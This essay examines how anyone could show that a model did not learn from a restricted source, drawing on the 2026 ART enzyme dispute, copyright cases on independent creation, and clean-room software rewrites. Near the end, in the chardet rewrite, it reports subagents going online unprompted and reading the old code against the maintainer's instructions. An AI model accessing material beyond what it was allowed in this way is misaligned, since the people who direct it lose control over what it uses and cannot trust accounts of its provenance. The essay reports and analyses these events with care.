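# What would count as proof that a model did not learn from a restricted source

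## What does it mean to say that a model did not learn from a source?

A *restricted source* is data that a developer may not use in making a model, or has promised not to use. Copyright and trade-secret law protect some of this data, and a rival's terms of service may forbid training on the rival's outputs. A developer may also have promised users not to train on their conversations. The term also covers hazardous material that a developer has decided to keep out of training for safety.

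When someone suspects that a model drew on a restricted source, the developer has to defend the claim that it didn't. This is hard, partly because people use "the model didn't learn from it" to mean quite different things, which call for different evidence.

### The enzyme dispute

A dispute from the autumn of 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. It began on September 23, when Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude models had found something new in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists." About 950 agents, copies of the model that each work alone with an assigned task and tools, had searched for 21 hours.

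*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search of 1.9 billion protein clusters for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote up 20 for people to read. One of the 20 was a family from "jumbo" phages, unusually large viruses of bacteria. Biologists already knew its reverse transcriptase. The gene for that enzyme sits next to a partner gene and many regularly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named the family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The row of repeats looks something like CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's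 gene editing, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, thought the discovery looked familiar. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Mestre first came across these enzymes in 2022, and that his team had worked on them for four years and nicknamed them "jumbotrons." The team had published none of this, but it regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre also kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account.

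He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and he says he cannot prove it. He told the Times he worried that the company had used what his team typed to train later models. In October, he told CNN he found it more plausible that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of press reports, reports that he has nevertheless stopped using Claude. It also mentions a mathematician who accused OpenAI's models of using his work without credit.

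Anthropic posted its report to the preprint server bioRxiv on October 11. The Copenhagen work was still unpublished in mid-October, as Recul noted, so outsiders could not compare the two findings.

### What Anthropic's evidence bears on

The match has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have trained Claude on Mestre's conversations. Someone on its biology team may have read them and steered the search. The team may have steered it using ordinary expert knowledge, which is close to what Mestre now suspects. Or the agents may have made the finding by examining DNA in a database, as the Copenhagen team had done before them.

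Anthropic's statement that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" is a claim about Claude's training history. If it is true and complete, Claude did not learn directly from those transcripts. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, though, and a training record that someone else could check would be much stronger evidence. It is also unclear whether "transcripts" includes summaries of transcripts, or practice problems that somebody wrote after reading a batch of them. There is no sign that Anthropic made either, but a denial meant to settle the matter would have to cover both.

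The company added that its molecular biology team has no access to user transcripts. This is relevant to whether a colleague read them, but not to whether the model was trained on them, since a data pipeline can take in a document that no biologist opens.

Yoon and colleagues report that transcripts of the agents' sessions show that Claude identified the family by examining the DNA directly and recognizing the repeats as atypical. One agent called the stretch beside the gene "spectacular" and wrote that it could see the array "by eye." The transcripts are decent evidence against human steering during the search, because they would include any hint typed in partway through. They are weaker evidence about training. A person who once read about repeats next to this enzyme, and has forgotten where, might open the right file and be sincerely surprised. Similarly, a model's written reasoning doesn't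 show which training documents, if any, made one stretch of DNA seem worth a second look.

The logs also start too late to rule out human direction at the outset. The authors chose reverse transcriptases as their test case. Like others in the field, they knew that in bacteria these enzymes often sit beside a partner protein and some non-coding RNA, so the surrounding region was an obvious place to look. Bot Mutiny also points to a second phase, after the search, in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude." None of this required anyone's private drafts, and it makes Mestre's October explanation fairly easy to believe.

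Yoon and colleagues attribute the recognition to particular internal signals in Claude Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the explanation that the agents found the array independently by looking, since a model with a general ability to detect repeats could notice an array it had never read about. But a model that had trained on Mestre's drafts would presumably have the same ability, so the signals do little to rule out that the model learned from them.

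The match is weaker evidence for the accusation than it first appears. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems," and Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways. The agents delivered 20 reports, any of which might have matched some laboratory's unpublished work. If many biologists use Claude, a laboratory with a match would quite likely have shared its work with Claude too. Such a coincidence somewhere in the field would not be very surprising, even if it startled the person affected.

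### How a source gets into a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and a fixed procedure for turning input text into output text. The weights start out random. In *pretraining*, the developer's software runs the model on huge amounts of text, has it predict each next fragment, and after every batch adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Later training adjusts the weights in the same way, but uses examples of good answers or tasks with a score for success. Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model.

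A model's weights do not contain a list of the documents that shaped them. Each document leaves tiny changes spread across the same numbers that every other document also changed, so nobody can look up a source by inspecting the model. A model can also use a source without being trained on it, because it works from whatever is in its input at the time of use, such as the prompt, attached files and search results. If someone had pasted Mestre's drafts into the agents' instructions, the discovery would have derived from his work even though the weights had never changed.

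Since inspection fails, the usual way to give "learned from" a definite meaning is a comparison. Imagine a *control model*, which the developer trains in the same way on the same data, minus the restricted source. The real model learned a capability from the source to the extent that the control model lacks it. Training involves chance, and so does an agent's search, so the comparison is between rates. Suppose that 100 repeats of the enzyme search with the real model turned up ART 80 times. If the control model found it 78 times, Mestre's conversations made next to no difference. If the control found it 3 times, they made nearly all of it. (The numbers are invented. Nobody has reported running this experiment on ART, and a control for a frontier model could cost about as much as the model itself.)

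The definition can fail in cases of what philosophers of causation call overdetermination. Suppose the training data held both Mestre's drafts and another laboratory's unpublished notes on the same repeats. Removing either one leaves the other for the model to learn from, so each comparison shows no difference, even though the model plainly got the idea from somewhere. This problem could well arise in practice, since Shipman reports that many people knew of these systems. Comparison with a control model shows whether the source was needed, but not whether the model in fact drew on it. That distinction matters in copyright law, where the doctrine of independent creation protects someone who did not copy, but not someone who copied without needing to.

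### Four claims in one sentence

"The model did not learn from it" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | What would make it false in the enzyme case |
|---|---|
| The source was not in the training data | The data held Mestre's conversations |
| No copy or paraphrase of the source was in the data | The data held a colleague's slides that restated the drafts |
| The weights do not depend on the source | Someone read the drafts and then designed a training task that rewards a model for checking the DNA beside reverse transcriptases |
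| This capability does not derive from the source | The agents would not have flagged ART if the drafts had never existed |

The top row, *exclusion*, is what developers usually assert, because it is a fact about their own files. It is also the narrowest of the four. A search for Mestre's name or account could find nothing even if the files contained the slides under someone else's name. Searching for paraphrases is harder, since a developer must first decide how loose a restatement still counts, and facts have no fixed wording to search for.

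The training task in the third row contains neither a copy nor a paraphrase of the drafts, and it might not mention ART or phages. Still, the weights would have been different without the drafts. The control model as defined above does not detect this dependence, because deleting the drafts from a dataset that never contained them leaves the control the same as the original. A test that did would have to remove everything that came about because of the source, including choices the developer made after seeing it. Nobody keeps records good enough for that, so in practice people settle for removing the source and whatever closely related material they can find.

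Requiring the weights to be independent of the source is also too strict. Training on a single extra document changes a great many weights, most of them by amounts that have no observable effect. If the source was not excluded from training, the weights almost certainly depend on it in this literal sense, so it makes more sense to ask how much they depend on it.

*Derivation*, the subject of the last row, is the claim that a capability or output exists because of the restricted source, by whatever route. It neither implies the other three claims nor follows from them. Even if Anthropic is entirely right about its training data, ART could derive from Mestre's work if the person who wrote the prompt had heard him talk about it. The drafts could also have been in the training set, contrary to the company's account, even though the agents would have found the array without them.

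In another biological case, anyone can find out what the training data was, and nobody disputes it. Samuel King and colleagues used a language model for genomes to generate working bacteriophages, which they described as novel. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) objects with an analogy. Suppose a model is further trained on 15,000 poems, 134 of them copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and produces verses about an albatross when prompted with that poem's opening line. That model has learned the *Rime*. The disagreement is about how much of the output came from the training data, and even a perfect record of that data would not settle it.

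Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A user who was promised privacy has a complaint as soon as their conversations enter the training set, whether or not the model learned anything from them. A scientist who wants credit for a discovery cares whether the model's output derives from their work. A developer who removed hazardous material for safety wants the model to lack the dangerous skill, so a model that has the skill anyway is a failure even if its training data contained none of that material.

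### How much a negative result is worth

Much of the evidence in such disputes comes from tests in which someone probes the model for signs of the source and reports finding none. To weigh such a report, a reader needs to know the test's *power*, which is how often it detects use of a source that the developer used, and its *false positive rate*, which is how often it indicates use of a source that the developer did not use.

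If 100 of 200 models used the source, a test with 60% power and a 5% false positive rate would detect 60 of them and miss 40. It would also wrongly flag 5 of the 100 models that did not use the source and clear the other 95. Of the 135 models with a negative result, 40, or about 30%, would have used the source. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that a model used the source from 50% to about 30%, which is some evidence that it did not, but far from proof. With 99% power and the same false positive rate, 96 models would test negative, and only 1 of them, or about 1%, would have used the source.

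The general form of this calculation uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the developer used the source, divided by its probability if the developer did not.

odds of use after the test = odds of use before the test × likelihood ratio

For the negative result above, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42. At 99% power it is 0.01 / 0.95, or about 0.01. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information. The starting odds also matter, and they have to come from evidence outside the test, such as whether the developer had the source and a reason to use it.

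| Probability of use before the test | After a negative result, 60% power | After a negative result, 99% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 4% | about 0.1% |
| 50% | about 30% | about 1% |
| 90% | about 79% | about 9% |

People who try to catch a developer are right to worry about false positives. In the 60% test, a positive result has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, and cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise that to 60. The same cut would hardly help to clear a developer, since it would only move the 30% in the middle row to 29%. How much a negative result does to clear a developer depends almost entirely on the test's power, so a report that a test "found no evidence" is nearly useless if it omits the power.

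A test's power also depends on the kind of use. A test might catch verbatim training on a document 99% of the time but flag training on a loose paraphrase no more often than it gives false positives. For the paraphrase, the likelihood ratio of a negative result is then 0.95 / 0.95, or 1. A negative result is therefore strong evidence for exclusion but no evidence about the second claim in the table of four. Running more tests helps only if they miss different things. Three independent tests with 60% power, all negative, would lower a 50% probability of use to about 7%, but the second and third versions of one method may add little to the first.

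Mestre's nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotron," can't be worked out from a DNA sequence, so one could test whether the version of Claude that ran the search was trained on the drafts by asking it what people call these enzymes. Suppose that a model trained on the drafts would give the name one time in five, and that other models practically never would. If Claude didn't give the name, the probability that it was trained on the drafts would fall from 50% only to about 44%. Giving the name would be much stronger evidence that it was, though perhaps not conclusive. The name looks like a pun on jumbo phages and retrons, a known group of bacterial systems built around a reverse transcriptase, and a model might come up with the same pun without having seen the drafts.

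The session logs and internal signals have no measured error rates, but we can still ask how much more likely this evidence would be if the developer had not used the source than if it had. A general ability to notice repeated DNA seems hardly more likely if the source was not used. For a company's denial, the answer depends on how often a company in that position would deny having used the source when it had, or would not know that it had.

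People who ask for "proof" can mean different things by it. A mathematical proof derives its conclusion from stated assumptions and allows no exceptions while those assumptions hold. A statistical proof relies on a procedure with a low, stated error rate. A legal proof persuades a judge or jury to the standard the law sets for the case, which in most civil suits is "more likely than not". A 30% probability that the model used the source would be too low for a claimant to meet that civil standard, and far too high for a scientist to report that the model never saw the source.

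## How do courts decide that a work was created independently?

In copyright law, someone who creates a work without copying an earlier one does not infringe its copyright, however similar the two works are. Justice O'Connor (1991), in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.*, gave the example of two poets who, unaware of each other, compose identical poems and can each hold a copyright. Courts therefore have long experience distinguishing copying from coincidence when nobody saw the work being made, and many of the best-known cases concern popular songs.

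### Proving copying without a witness

Without a witness to copying, a claimant usually has to show that the defendant had *access* to the earlier work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see or hear it, and point to similarities that suggest copying. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, said that these similarities must be ones that coincidence, independent creation or a common earlier source would not explain. They can include material that nobody owns, such as a stock chord sequence, because at this stage the court is deciding only whether the defendant copied, not whether the defendant took enough protected material to infringe.

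A claimant who cannot show that the defendant had access to a work can argue that the similarity is so striking that the defendant must have had access. Ronald Selle tried this against the Bee Gees. He wrote "Let It End" in 1975, played it two or three times around Chicago with a small band, and sent it to eleven recording and publishing companies, eight of which returned it. In 1978 he heard "How Deep Is Your Love" and thought he recognized his own tune. His expert, a music professor, compared the opening eight bars, which have 34 notes in Selle's song and 40 in the Bee Gees', and found that 24 notes matched in pitch and position. When Maurice Gibb heard part of Selle's melody, he identified it as the Bee Gees' own. The jury found for Selle.

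In *Selle v. Gibb*, the trial judge overturned the jury's verdict for Selle, and Judge Cudahy (1984) upheld that decision on appeal. Selle had no evidence that the Bee Gees had ever had access to his song, so a jury could only guess that they had. His expert also had not addressed the possibility that both songs drew on a common source. One exhibit, a tape, compared the two songs with Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a Lennon and McCartney song and two of Barry Gibb's earlier compositions, and all of them sounded at least superficially alike. Selle had to explain why the similarity to his song meant more than the others.

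In his commentary on the case, Charles Cronin notes that on this reasoning no degree of similarity could make up for such weak evidence of access, and that other courts and writers have found this too hard on claimants. Some invented numbers help to show who is right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a songwriter has heard an obscure song. A songwriter who has heard it would produce a match this close one time in 10, and one who hasn't would do so one time in 10,000. The match then raises the probability that the songwriter had heard the song from 1% to about 91%. If the tune is so ordinary that one songwriter in 100 would write it without hearing the song, the match raises the probability only to about 9%. If the tune is unusual, as in the first case, but the composer kept the song in a locked drawer and the starting chance was one in a million, the match raises the probability only to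 about 0.1%.

An unusual enough match can make up for weak evidence of access, as the critics say. But Cudahy was right to ask how unusual the tune was, and Selle's expert had given the jury almost no evidence about that.

### When access is easy to show

For decades the Ninth Circuit applied an "inverse ratio rule", under which a claimant with stronger proof of access had to show less similarity. It abandoned the rule in *Skidmore*, a case about whether the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" copied "Taurus", an earlier song by the guitarist Randy Wolfe. Jimmy Page of Led Zeppelin admitted owning an album with "Taurus" on it and said he didn't know the song, but the jury found that he and his bandmate Robert Plant had access to it.

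The judges gave several reasons for dropping the rule. Nobody had ever explained how much access offset how much similarity. The rule favored owners of popular works, because defendants are more likely to have heard them. And when almost any song or film is available on demand, a claimant can establish access with a "trivial showing" that the work is online.

The old rule had some basis in probability, because a songwriter who has heard a song is more likely to have copied it. But once a court has established that the songwriter heard it, evidence that the song sold widely adds little, and no evidence of access can make two different songs similar. Courts had also been unclear about whether the rule applied to copying or to the separate question of how much the defendant took. The Ninth Circuit still allows access as circumstantial evidence of copying, which seems to be the sensible part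 of the rule.

Led Zeppelin won because the jury found that the original elements of "Taurus" were not similar enough to "Stairway to Heaven", so the jury never had to decide whether Page had borrowed from "Taurus". A defendant can therefore win a copyright case without anyone finding that the work was created independently, and a developer's victory in court would not necessarily show that its model had learned nothing from the claimant's work.

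### Who has to prove what

In American courts, the claimant has to prove that copying is more likely than not. Access and substantial similarity together raise a presumption of copying, which the defendant can answer with evidence of independent creation. The claimant then has to prove that the defendant in fact copied. In *Calhoun v. Lillenas Publishing* (2002), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that independent creation is a denial of the claimant's case, not an "affirmative defense" that the defendant would have to prove. The defendant therefore wins if the evidence on copying is evenly balanced.

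The English rules are similar. In *Sheeran & Ors v Chokri & Ors*, Mr Justice Zacaroli (2022) explained that the legal burden stays with whoever alleges infringement. If that person proves access and enough similarity, the accused has to produce evidence against conscious copying. The accused does not have to do this for an allegation of subconscious copying, which the judge decides on all the evidence.

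Zacaroli also refused to accept that uploading a song to the internet was enough to shift the burden, since people upload tens of thousands of new songs every day. How much evidence of access a claimant needs depends on the music. A little may be enough if the earlier work is intricate and the later one is very close to it, but not if the earlier work is simple and uses common elements. The invented numbers above involve much the same trade-off.

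### Evidence of how the work came about

The Bee Gees did not read or write music, so they composed onto tape. The court heard a work tape made in January 1977 at a studio outside Paris, on which the brothers hum and sing bits of the tune while a keyboard player plays along. Selle did not contradict the witnesses who described the session.

The tape seems to have missed the very beginning of the process. Even a complete tape would have shown what people sang but not where they got it, since someone who had heard "Let It End" could have hummed it during the recording. The tape was persuasive mainly because Selle had so little evidence that anyone in the room had heard his song.

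The Eleventh Circuit has accepted uncontradicted testimony as enough to show that a work was created independently. The Eleventh Circuit (1986) rejected a claim against the writers of "I'd Like to Buy the World a Coke" on that basis. It later took the same approach when Ronald Calhoun claimed that Robert McGee's chorus "Emmanuel" copied his song "Before His Eyes", which Calhoun had recorded in 1970 and which had earned him $11 in royalties. Several witnesses swore that they had watched McGee, then an associate pastor in Seattle, write the chorus during a church service in 1976. The judges found the two melodies "practically identical" but ruled against Calhoun without a trial, because he had offered nothing to contradict the witnesses. They reasoned that the number of notes is limited and that more than one composer might well arrive at the same short, simple melody.

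The court had much more evidence in Ed Sheeran's case. In 2018 Sheeran and his co-writers asked the English High Court to declare that "Shape of You" did not infringe copyright in "Oh Why", by Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue. Each song repeats a short phrase, "Oh I" in Sheeran's and "Oh why" in Chokri's, on the first four notes of a rising minor pentatonic scale, a five-note scale common in pop and blues.

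Zacaroli reconstructed the writing session from audio files and phone recordings from October 12, 2016. At 11:42 someone in the studio first saved a project with a looping marimba part. At 11:46 a phone recorded Sheeran saying that something "might be a bit close to the bone" and then singing the four notes to the word "heya". He recorded the notes as "Oh I" at 12:29, and the writers had a complete demo by 18:25.

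The intermediate versions were more useful than the times. Sheeran had thought he was getting too close to another song, and Chokri's side argued that it was "Oh Why". Sheeran and his co-writer Steven McCutcheon remembered discussing "No Diggity", a song with a "heyo" chant that Sheeran had performed before, and the "heya" take fits their account well. The loop's bass notes were also the same four notes as the phrase, so the writers had been hearing them repeatedly. In the following weeks Sheeran tried replacing the phrase with a guitar and then brought it back. Zacaroli found this history "compelling evidence" that the phrase came from somewhere other than "Oh Why".

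The record had gaps. John McDaid, the third writer, had probably deleted some of his voice notes from that day, and some of the studio's sound files were labelled "Oh Why". Zacaroli accepted that McDaid often deleted such notes and that a recording engineer had typed what he thought he heard. A judge who distrusted the witnesses might have been less reassured by the same files.

Chokri's lawyers called the match a "one-in-a-million" chance. Zacaroli treated that as only a starting point, because people only remark on coincidences when two works are noticeably alike. He focused more on how ordinary each shared element was, and found the same patterns elsewhere in "Shape of You", in Sheeran's earlier songs and in other people's hits.

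Similarities can also have a practical cause. Two programs that read the same file format have to handle the same fields in the same order, so a match in that order is weak evidence of copying. The enzyme dispute is an extreme case of a common source. Anyone who correctly described the ART system would mention the reverse transcriptase, its partner gene and the row of repeats, because all of them are in the DNA. A match in some arbitrary choice, such as an odd name, or in a mistaken measurement would be much harder to explain without copying.

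### Copying without knowing it

Other people were present when George Harrison wrote "My Sweet Lord", but that did not help him in court. He began the song backstage in Copenhagen, playing two chords and singing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" until his friends joined in, and developed it about a week later in a London studio with the singer Billy Preston. At trial, Harrison could not say who had come up with the crucial notes, or when.

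The earlier song was "He's So Fine" by the Chiffons, which was number one in the United States for five weeks and one of the top hits in England for seven weeks in 1963. It consists mainly of one short motif sung four times and then another sung four times. Harrison's song, first recorded in 1970, has the first motif four times and the second three times, with the same grace note (a brief ornament) in the same place. Neither motif was new, but Harrison's own expert admitted that he had never come across that sequence elsewhere.

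In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), Judge Owen ruled that Harrison had infringed, even though he believed Harrison had not copied deliberately. He concluded that the combination of sounds had pleased Harrison because "his subconscious knew it already had worked in a song" that he did not consciously remember.

Owen could not observe Harrison's subconscious. He inferred subconscious copying because Harrison knew the earlier song and the pattern was hard to arrive at by chance. The grace note makes it a bit hard to believe that Harrison just liked the sequence for the same reasons as its first composer. An honest denial is good evidence against deliberate copying, but much weaker evidence that an earlier work had no influence, since people forget where they heard things.

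English courts also recognize that copying can be subconscious, but they require proof that the composer was familiar with the earlier work and that it contributed to the later one. When Chokri's lawyer asked Sheeran whether he could exclude having heard "Oh Why", he answered, "I can't, and that is why we are here." The judge, Zacaroli, nevertheless found that Sheeran had not heard it. The song had 12,914 views on YouTube after more than two years, the radio had played it twice, late at night, and Chokri's team had never sent it to Sheeran or his manager.

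### Errors and planted entries

In *Feist*, a Kansas phone company called Rural Telephone Service refused to license its telephone listings to Feist Publications, which wanted them for a directory covering a larger area. Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Four of these were fictitious listings that Rural had inserted to detect copying, and Feist could not have found them by surveying residents independently. The other matches prove little by themselves, since two independently compiled directories of the same town should agree on people's phone numbers.

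Feist argued that it was free to copy the listings because they were facts. O'Connor and the other justices reversed the judgment that Rural had won. Copyright can protect an original selection or arrangement of facts, but not the facts themselves, because a person who discovers a fact has not created it. On that reasoning, Mario Rodríguez Mestre could have a copyright in the wording of his drafts, but not in the fact that the enzymes they describe exist.

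Accidental errors can expose copying, just as planted ones can. Cudahy observed that when a later song repeats an apparent mistake from an earlier one, a connection between the two becomes more likely. Some differences can also suggest copying. In an earlier case about a catalogue, judges treated a competitor's crude rewording as evidence that it was trying to hide its copying.

The absence of such traces is much weaker evidence of independence. Feist had hired people to check 4,935 of Rural's listings. More careful checkers would have removed the four fictitious listings and kept the rest, and the directory would still have been just as much a copy. The same problem affects *canaries*, random strings that people plant in documents to detect whether a developer later trains on them, because a developer might filter out the string and keep the rest of the document.

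### Trade secrets and patents

Trade secret law forbids acquiring or using a secret by improper means, such as theft or breach of confidence. A competitor who works out the same secret independently does not violate it. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering and "independent derivation" from its definition of improper means.

The evidence in trade secret disputes tends to be different, because a secret can help someone without leaving a recognizable trace in the result. A chemist who has seen a rival's list of failed experiments can save a year of work and still end up with a product that looks nothing like the rival's. Comparing the two products would then reveal little, so the two sides have to argue about laboratory notebooks, emails, and who used to work for whom.

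In patent law, independent invention is no defense to infringement. A patent holder can sue anyone who makes, uses or sells the invention without permission, including someone who had never heard of the patent. Independence can still affect damages, because American courts may increase them for willful infringement. Some businesses that were already using the invention commercially also have a limited defense. But a developer would not escape liability for infringing a patent by proving that its model was never exposed to it.

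### When the author is a model

McGee could swear that he had used no sheet music. A language model can't give that kind of evidence, because it doesn't remember its training as a series of events. When someone asks whether it has read a certain book, it produces an answer the same way it produces any other text, so the answer may be right but isn't eyewitness testimony. If the model can recite the book, that is far better evidence that it has read it. The developer's engineers can testify about which files they used and what instructions they gave, but they usually can't say why the model wrote a particular line.

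Access is also easier to presume for a model. Zacaroli could dismiss an upload as weak evidence because a person hears only a tiny fraction of the songs online. A developer that collects text from much of the public web takes in a far larger fraction, so it is reasonable to suspect that its model was trained on any page that was public before the data was gathered. Some developers filter heavily and none collects everything, but it seems fair to expect the developer to show that the page was left out. For public text, then, a model is often in Harrison's position, because it was probably exposed to the text but has no useful recollection of the exposure.

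The older cases are more helpful to developers when the source is private. Courts do not assume that everyone connected with an organization has seen what was sent to it. Calhoun had sent his song to a music company, but he could not show that McGee had any connection with that company or its later owner before writing "Emmanuel". In *Bridgette Burgin v. Tim LaHaye*, a writer had entered her work in a large competition where one of the defendants was a judge. He had judged a different category and a different round, and the court thought it too speculative to conclude that he might have seen her entry.

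Mestre's drafts were on a private Claude account, so a claim based on them would similarly need a link between that account and the model that ran the search. An automated data pipeline would be enough, without a person as the link.

An AI agent's logs record how it put the result together, but they begin after training has already shaped the model. The Bee Gees' tape had a similar weakness, since it began after they could have heard Selle's song. Courts could accept that because the band had probably never heard it. If a model has probably seen the source, a log of it working something out should count for less. The log would count for more if it traced a distinctive feature of the result to something the model was allowed to use, as the recordings in Sheeran's case did with "No Diggity".

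Selle's expert testified that the two songs could not have been written independently, and that he knew of no two songs by different composers with as many striking similarities. With models, unlike songwriters, researchers could replace that kind of impression with a measured rate of coincidence by comparing the model with a control model, or with an equally capable model known not to have had the source.

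## What does a clean room prove when the programmer is a language model?

A software company that wants to match a rival's program without copying its code can write its own version in a *clean room*, a procedure in which the programmers never see the original and work only from a checked specification. This gives the company evidence before any dispute begins. In 2026 several developers used language models to rewrite other people's software and defended the results in clean-room terms. In at least one case, the original was almost certainly in the model's training data.

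### How the procedure works

The licensing lawyer Meeker, in *AI Could Be Your Next Team for Clean Room Development*, and the law firm Reed Smith describe much the same process. With the separate reviewer that some companies add, it goes like this:

1. A specification team studies the original and writes down what it does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs.
2. A reviewer takes out anything in the specification that reproduces the original authors' own way of writing the program, which copyright may protect.
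3. An implementation team that has never seen the original writes new code from the specification, on machines that hold no copy of the original.
4. The implementation team tests its code and fixes the bugs. The specification team may confirm that the specification is accurate, but may not suggest a fix, because the fix might come from the original.
5. Everyone keeps dated records of what they read, wrote and passed on.

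Replying to ballombe (2025) in *How to check copyright?* on the Linux news site LWN, a commenter called farnz explained why a clean room is good evidence against copying. The specification is the only route from the original to the new code, so a skeptic can check for copying by reading that one document, without having to find out what the programmers remember.

If everyone follows the rules, a clean room shows that the programmers did not copy the original's code, which is most of what matters in copyright. It does not show that the new program is independent of the original. The new program derives from the original by design, because the specification team reads the original to make the new program do the same things. A clean room is much less useful against a trade secret claim, because the specification can describe a secret method in different words.

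### What clean rooms have established

The famous early clean rooms produced substitutes for the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) describes how Compaq used two teams to write one in 1982. Phoenix Technologies followed in 1984, according to *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* (Gregg and Koustenis, 2026). IBM had printed its BIOS code in a technical manual, so Phoenix needed a programmer who hadn't read it. It reportedly chose one who had worked with a Texas Instruments chip and had no experience with Intel's. No court ruled on Phoenix's BIOS, but other computer makers were willing to buy it.

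A federal judge in California weighed clean-room code as evidence in *NEC v. Intel* (1989). Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor. NEC's engineer had studied Intel's microcode before writing NEC's, so NEC could hardly deny access. For the lawsuit, NEC hired another programmer to write microcode for the same task without seeing Intel's. Parts of that version also resembled Intel's. The judge treated this as strong evidence that the similarities in NEC's product came from what the hardware and the instruction set required.

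NEC's clean room was closer to an experiment than to a way of making a product. It showed roughly how similar two pieces of microcode turn out when nobody copies. Ronald Selle's expert could not give the jury a comparable estimate for songs.

In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), Altai had used a clean room to replace code copied from Computer Associates. A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai brought its source code with him, and about 30% of one Altai program came from it. Altai's managers learned of this when Computer Associates sued. As Gregg and Koustenis recount, Altai then excluded that programmer, locked the original away and gave the rewrite to people who had never worked on the tainted version. The appeals court found no copyright liability for the rewritten program. It set aside the ideas and the elements that the task required, then compared what was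 left of the two programs rather than relying on the procedure alone. It sent the trade secret claims back for further proceedings.

No American statute requires a clean room or makes it a defense. The phrase is shorthand for an argument that the defendant created the work independently, and a defendant can make that argument with other evidence or win on other grounds. In *Sony v. Connectix*, Connectix copied Sony's BIOS while developing its product and still won on fair use grounds, because the finished product contained none of Sony's code. The programmer antirez has called clean rooms "just an optimization in case of litigation", which seems about right.

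### When a model joins the implementation team

Suppose a company keeps the five steps but gives the third to a language model that was trained on the original. The company can still write and review the specification as before. The third step fails because the model has already been exposed to the original, and telling it not to use that material doesn't undo the exposure. The records don't help, because they begin after training, like the logs of the enzyme search.

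If a specification includes the original program's name or a list of its files, a model trained on that program may reproduce code that isn't in the specification. The same details would be harmless to a programmer who had never seen the original. A skeptic who reads the specification can therefore check whether it passed on the old code, but not whether the model reproduced that code from its training.

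Another LWN commenter, mb, argued that this is no worse than an ordinary clean room. In mb's analogy, the software that trains a model reads the code, the software that runs it does not, and the weights pass between them much as documentation passes between two teams. The analogy fails because nobody can read through weights and strike out copied passages, as a reviewer can with a specification. This matters because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

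People draw opposite conclusions from this. ballombe holds that a model with access to all the code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, is disqualified from writing the new program. When Windows code leaked, the developers of Wine, which runs Windows programs on other systems, followed a similar rule and advised one another not to look at it. farnz replied that exposure only removes one piece of evidence. The developer can no longer say "we had no access", but can still argue from the finished code that it contains nothing protected.

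Clean rooms for public code were imperfect even with human programmers. Meeker notes that nobody can prove they lacked access to something publicly available, so companies usually settle for a workplace with no local copy. But a large coding model is much more likely to have been trained on a given public library than a programmer is to have read it.

### The chardet rewrite

Chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, has over 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a license that lets anyone change the code but requires them to release modified versions on the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, wanted a more permissive license, partly because the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. In early March 2026, after rewriting the library with Claude in five days, he released version 7.0.0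 under the permissive MIT license.

Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to do this, since they "had ample exposure to the originally licensed code". Blanchard agreed that he had not kept the separation a clean room requires. But he called the method "a means to an end" and said he could show by measurement that the new code was independent.

He also said that he had started "in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree." His own records show that this claim was too strong. Blanchard reports in *chardet rewrite controversy* that he later searched the session transcripts for every time old code had entered Claude's context, the text a model is working from at a given moment. On the first day, he blocked two attempts by subagents (helper copies of the model) to look through the old folder, but he also told Claude to consult three old files for data and ideas. Two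 days later, subagents went online without being asked and read all 567 lines of the old version's central file.

Blanchard's summary attributes the reads to subagents that ignored his instructions, but his log shows that he requested several of them himself. To his credit, he published transcripts that let anyone see this. They also show, in his favor, that Claude had written and committed the whole detection engine before the subagents opened the central file, so that file, at least, could not have shaped the engine during the project.

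Claude had also learned about chardet in training. When Blanchard asked it to describe the library's internals from memory, it explained in detail how chardet tests whether a sequence of bytes is valid. But it got the class hierarchy wrong, omitted three components and made up names for states that are only numbered in the real code. Blanchard infers from these errors that the model could not reliably reconstruct the code. They are weak evidence, because a model that misdescribes a program in prose might still reproduce one of its functions when writing one for the same job.

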